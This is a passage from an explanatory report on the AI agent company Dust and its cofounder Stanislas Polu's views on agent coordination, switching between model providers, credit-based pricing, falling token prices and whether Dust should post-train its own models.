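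Polu was wrong about the timing but roughly right about the mechanism. He told Sequoia that formal mathematics should "unlock something at some point", because the model can learn from the proof checker without people marking its work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to this kind of training.

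It also explains some of the unevenness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that depends on judgment, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The explanation is incomplete, because OpenAI's agents usually failed at code that serves models, even though a computer can test it. But it fits the weekly meeting quite well. The agent looks up the revenue, which has a right answer, and asks the slide's owner what deserves attention that week, which is a matter of judgment.

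### Week-long tasks and coordination

Polu thinks that when an agent takes on longer tasks, it will organise the work and several people will steer it. One person can easily supervise half a day of work, but he argues that hardly any week-long job stays within one team. Even a week of programming usually involves a product manager, a designer or somebody who runs the servers. At VivaTech he said, "The bottleneck shifts from generation to coordination", meaning that producing the work will become easier than getting people to agree on it.

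Dust sells the shared workspace that such a future would require, so Polu has an obvious interest in the prediction. But he also has some experience to support it. He told French Tech Journal that Dust's engineers now spend less time writing code and more time deciding what to build, which takes much more discussion between people.

METR measures its week-long tasks by how long one expert would need, but Polu means work that no single person could finish alone, so those tasks can't settle the question. The weekly meeting isn't a good test either. It spreads over two days, but most of that time is waiting, and in 2024 Polu thought automating it would save only about an hour. It also needs several people because its purpose is to hear from each team.

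Agents could reduce the need for coordination. In the Sequoia interview, Hubert described assistants that explain code changes in plain English, so that someone in marketing no longer has to interrupt an engineer to find out what happened. If an agent can answer most questions between departments, a week-long task may need fewer people. Coordination is harder to remove when someone has to make a decision. An agent can tell a designer's colleagues what the designer chose last month, but it can't approve a new design on the designer's behalf unless the company gives it that authority.

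A better test of Polu's prediction would be to give an agent the same week-long project twice, steered once by one person and once by a product manager, a designer and an engineer. If the group got a better result without taking much longer, pods would be useful well beyond meetings. If one well-informed person did just as well, Dust would be solving a problem that shrinks as models improve.

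## Choosing and switching between model providers

A company that changes the model behind an agent has to test the agent again on each task. Polu still wants companies to be free to switch models at any time, because nobody knows which supplier will have the best model next.

### Dust's model menu

Dust started as a tool for running sequences of model calls, so it already had one interface to every provider it used, and it kept building on that interface. In November 2024 Polu told Latent Space that over the previous two years the best model had sometimes been OpenAI's and sometimes Anthropic's. Dust therefore let whoever built an agent pick its model. One of the hosts objected that non-technical users shouldn't have to make that choice. Polu replied that Dust had a "sane default", which it updated to the latest good model, and that the menu for changing models was in the advanced settings,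 where mainly technical people would look for it.

He concedes most of the objection in his reply, since a menu that most people never open gives them little freedom. Dust has since moved closer to the host's view. According to Dust, users now pick one of three levels, Basic, Standard or Premium, or open a longer list of named models. Each level is an ordered list of models, and an agent runs on the first one available to that customer. Dust revises these lists after periodic benchmarks, which it had put off in 2024, so an agent left on Standard gets newer models without anyone editing the agent.

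The three levels don't match models to individual requests, so a one-line question and a comparison of forty contracts go to the same model if both are on Standard. Anthropic wrote in its case study that an automatic router, which would send each request to the model best suited to it, was coming soon. During outages, Dust sends new messages to the next model on the list, but if a builder has tied an agent to one model, it only shows a warning. Dust also won't switch models partway through a message, because repeating the run could send the same email twice.

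Hubert told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that some customers were interested in moving away from OpenAI's models, the original default, and that some of the people who tried Anthropic's then-latest Claude Sonnet stayed with it. He warned that people often switch just to try something else.

### Two futures

Sequoia's hosts also asked why a router wouldn't eventually hide the models from customers. Polu described two possible futures. In the first, models keep improving quickly. He expected a few big labs to keep competing for the lead in that case, because the main known way to improve models was to make them larger, which takes huge numbers of chips. A company tied to one lab would sometimes be stuck with the second-best model, so the ability to switch would stay valuable.

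In the other future, progress stops and everybody catches up. Polu joked that a MacBook would then be able to train "a GPT6 in a few hours". Tokens, the pieces of text that models process and generate and providers charge for, would become a commodity. Companies would no longer need a router, and every company, including Dust, would have its own model.

Dust's menu of models is worth much less in the second future, so one host's remark that Dust seemed to win either way is too generous. Dust would have to rely on its connectors, permissions and shared workspace, and the labs would have more reason to compete on those too. In a review of its 2025 findings, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a fixed level of capability is hard to defend, so companies must keep improving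 their models or offer something else, such as better integrations. Integrations are a large part of what Dust sells.

So far the world looks more like the first future, although open models matter more than they did. Polu had predicted that an open model would briefly take the lead in 2024, but none had by the time of the interview. He also said that the best open model would probably be too large for most companies to run, and Hubert added that customers would then still pay somebody else to run it. The models Dust currently offers support Hubert's point. Besides models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, Dust offers several with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, which outside companies run for it.

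### Electricity and Claude Cowork

At VivaTech in 2026, Polu described the freedom to switch model providers as "sovereignty", a word European politicians usually apply to countries. He said sovereignty starts inside the company. According to French Tech Journal, he said "You want to buy your machines separately from your energy", comparing dependence on one model provider to having electrical appliances that work with only one supplier's electricity.

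Changing model providers is like changing electricity suppliers as far as the contract is concerned, but the product may change too. A kettle works the same way after its owner changes supplier, while two models with the same instructions may choose different tools and write different reports. Of the models Dust offers, the open model GLM-5.3 comes closest to electricity, because customers can get the same model through Fireworks AI in the United States or Mistral in the European Union.

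The comparison also leaves out the company that makes the appliances, in this case Dust. A customer with several hundred agents on Dust can change their models from a menu, but leaving Dust would mean rebuilding their connections, permissions and pods elsewhere. Dust's code is public and anyone may copy it, which partly addresses this problem. But Polu told Latent Space that the code's value lies in the people who keep working on it, and a customer who copied the code wouldn't get them.

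In June 2026 the host of MLOps Community asked Polu why a customer shouldn't simply use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Polu claimed three advantages for Dust. Several people can work on the same job in a Dust pod, which is hard in Cowork because it runs on one person's computer. Dust also gives administrators more control over who gets which tools, skills and data; he called Cowork a bit of a "Far West" in this respect. Finally, Dust's customers aren't tied to one supplier's models.

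Anthropic could copy the shared workspace and the controls, and Polu limited part of his criticism to Cowork "as of today". Anthropic has much less reason to sell OpenAI's models, so choice of model is probably the longest-lasting advantage over Anthropic. It offers little protection against other rivals, though. Microsoft's *Model Provider Selection* describes an agent product that lets customers switch between OpenAI and Anthropic in the settings, although Microsoft chooses the exact version.

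### From flat prices to credits

Polu had always assumed that tokens would quickly become cheap if models stopped improving, but he told MLOps Community that he had abandoned this assumption in the past few weeks or months. Demand had grown so much that the computing capacity to run models was scarce, and companies that had bought capacity in advance could keep their margins high. So even if models never improved again, tokens wouldn't be close to free in six months. He still expects them to end up costing little more than the power needed to generate them, but he wouldn't say whether that would take one year or a hundred.

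This makes his case for switching stronger than it was in 2024. If capacity stays scarce after models become equally good, customers will still want to move to whichever supplier has spare capacity or charges less.

Dust charged a flat price, which Polu compared to a buffet, because it wanted people to use agents as much as possible and expected costs to fall. Then models improved sharply at the end of 2025, and he said the flat price was no longer sustainable. According to Anthropic's case study, Dust saved roughly $10,000 a day, or about 18% of its spending on models, which implies a bill of about $55,000 a day before the saving and $45,000 after it. The lower figure comes to more than $16 million a year, for a company that has raised a little over $60 million in total.

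Dust now sells credits. According to Dust, an interaction costs more when the text is longer or the model more capable, and each tool action adds a fixed charge. When the AI processing for a task started in Dust's web app reaches 600 credits, Dust pauses and asks whether to continue. GitHub (2026) similarly moved its coding assistant, Copilot, to credits on 1 June, and Gizmodo reports that Anthropic's enterprise plans now combine a fee per seat with a charge for use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes a market in which customers pay for access and then again for what they use.

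Polu's best argument for credits is that they let Dust offer every model. A company with flat prices can't afford to serve an excellent but very expensive model, while a company with credits can let customers decide whether it is worth the money. Credits also give customers a reason to choose a cheaper model, which the flat price didn't. The drawback is that bills are hard to predict, and the employee who selects Premium usually isn't the person who pays. Administrators can therefore limit which levels each employee may use.

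### Cheaper capability and larger bills

Dust's costs rose while model prices fell steeply. The investment firm Wing VC estimates in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026) that the price of a fixed capability falls roughly tenfold a year. The price of models about as capable as GPT-3 fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens in three years. The rate depends heavily on the test used to measure capability, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

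These prices are for a fixed capability, but many customers move to the newest model, which may cost more than the one it replaces. According to Tunguz's *There’s not enough AI*, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5.

Agents also use far more tokens than they used to. At each step, an agent normally sends the model the whole session so far, so the model rereads the early material each time. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the session. The table shows how many tokens the model reads in total, and what the run costs compared with a five-step run at the old price.

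| Steps in the run | Tokens read | Cost at the old price | Cost after a tenfold price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 36,000 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 300,000 | 20 | 2 |

A run of 24 steps, the most Dust now supports, has fewer than five times as many steps as the short run but reads twenty times as much. Even after a year of price cuts, it costs more than the short run did. But an eight-step run is still much cheaper, so longer runs alone probably don't explain Dust's bill. The price of the newest models and the growing number of runs must matter too.

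The evidence since June supports Polu's point about scarcity only for the best models. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Over about the last month of that period, frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%, so some of the price drop may come from businesses choosing cheaper models rather than suppliers cutting prices. Epoch AI expected this kind of split, in which a shortage of computing capacity raises the price of frontier models while everyday users move to smaller ones.

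There are also signs of the high margins he described. Wing VC cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's margin on running its models rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply.

The businesses in Ramp's data seem to care less about using the best models than Polu does. His case for switching still holds, since having a choice of models is just as useful for moving to a cheaper model as to a better one.

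### What it costs to support many models

Anthropic reports that Dust tailors its strategy for prompting and context to each model, and that users never see this. As an example of how models differ, Polu said in 2024 that Claude Sonnet wrote out some reasoning before it called a tool, which made its calls more accurate, but didn't do so when it was only answering a question. He also suspected, without proof, that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was still better at tool calls than the newer GPT-4o. If he was right, a customer could make an agent worse by moving to a newer model from the same provider.

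Cost savings can also be specific to a supplier. The savings of $10,000 a day came from prompt caching, in which the supplier stores its processing of text that many requests share and charges less to reuse it. Dust worked with Anthropic's engineers on how long to keep each kind of text, and raised the share of input that came from the cache from 30% to 65%. A different model can't use Claude's cache, so when an employee switches models halfway through a long conversation, the new model has to process everything from the beginning.

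A lab has an easier job because it can train a model and its agent software together. Anthropic can train Claude on the tools in Cowork, and change the tools if Claude uses them badly. The host of MLOps Community said that models have already been trained on existing tools and may take a few model generations to use a new one well. Dust reduces this problem by making the shared files in a pod look like an ordinary file system, which every leading model can already use. But Dust can't train Claude or GPT to be good at coordinating eight colleagues in a pod.

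It is hard to tell from Dust's experience how much an agent's results depend on which supplier's model it uses. Anthropic's figures on longer runs compare Claude models with earlier Claude models. Its case study quotes Dust as finding that Claude "consistently stood out" for following instructions, writing and using tools, but gives no scores for competitors. This praise is in tension with Polu's argument. If Claude is consistently the best at what agents need, most customers should choose it and stay, and the menu of models is mainly a backup. The menu is more useful if the best model keeps changing, but then the praise may soon be out of date.

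Low prices alone may not persuade many companies to switch providers. Wing VC cites a finding by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that open-source models' share of companies' workloads fell even though these models were far cheaper. Ramp's figures don't necessarily contradict this, because the big labs sell cheaper models too.

### Whether Dust should own a model

Dust's founders decided early not to train models. Their slogan was "No GPUs before PMF", meaning they wouldn't pay for AI chips until they had a product that customers clearly wanted. Hubert told Sequoia that building a frontier model would have been an expensive gamble before they knew what people would use it for. Polu had convinced him that fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on a company's data was usually a bad idea too, partly because the company would have to keep paying to repeat it.

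Polu was less firm about the long run. He told Latent Space in 2024 that in AI products the model is very close to what the user sees, so a company that grows large and wants to control its product may have to own the model. He meant post-training, which adapts an existing model to particular work. He said that training one from scratch "would be crazy". He had no strong opinion on whether Dust would ever post-train its own models, but thought that user feedback might one day help to tune models for each customer.

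"Own your intelligence" has since become standard advice. Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* lists it among the sayings repeated to AI startups as if they were rules, and describes it as less useful for early-stage startups. Dust is past that stage and could adapt the open models it offers.

Post-training would make switching harder, though. Dust would have to repeat much of the work whenever a better base model appeared, which was Polu's objection to fine-tuning. It could limit this work by adapting a small model for one frequent job, such as sorting support tickets, and using the models on its menu for everything else. If Dust trained a model to work especially well in pods, it would have the same reason as Anthropic to steer customers towards its own model.
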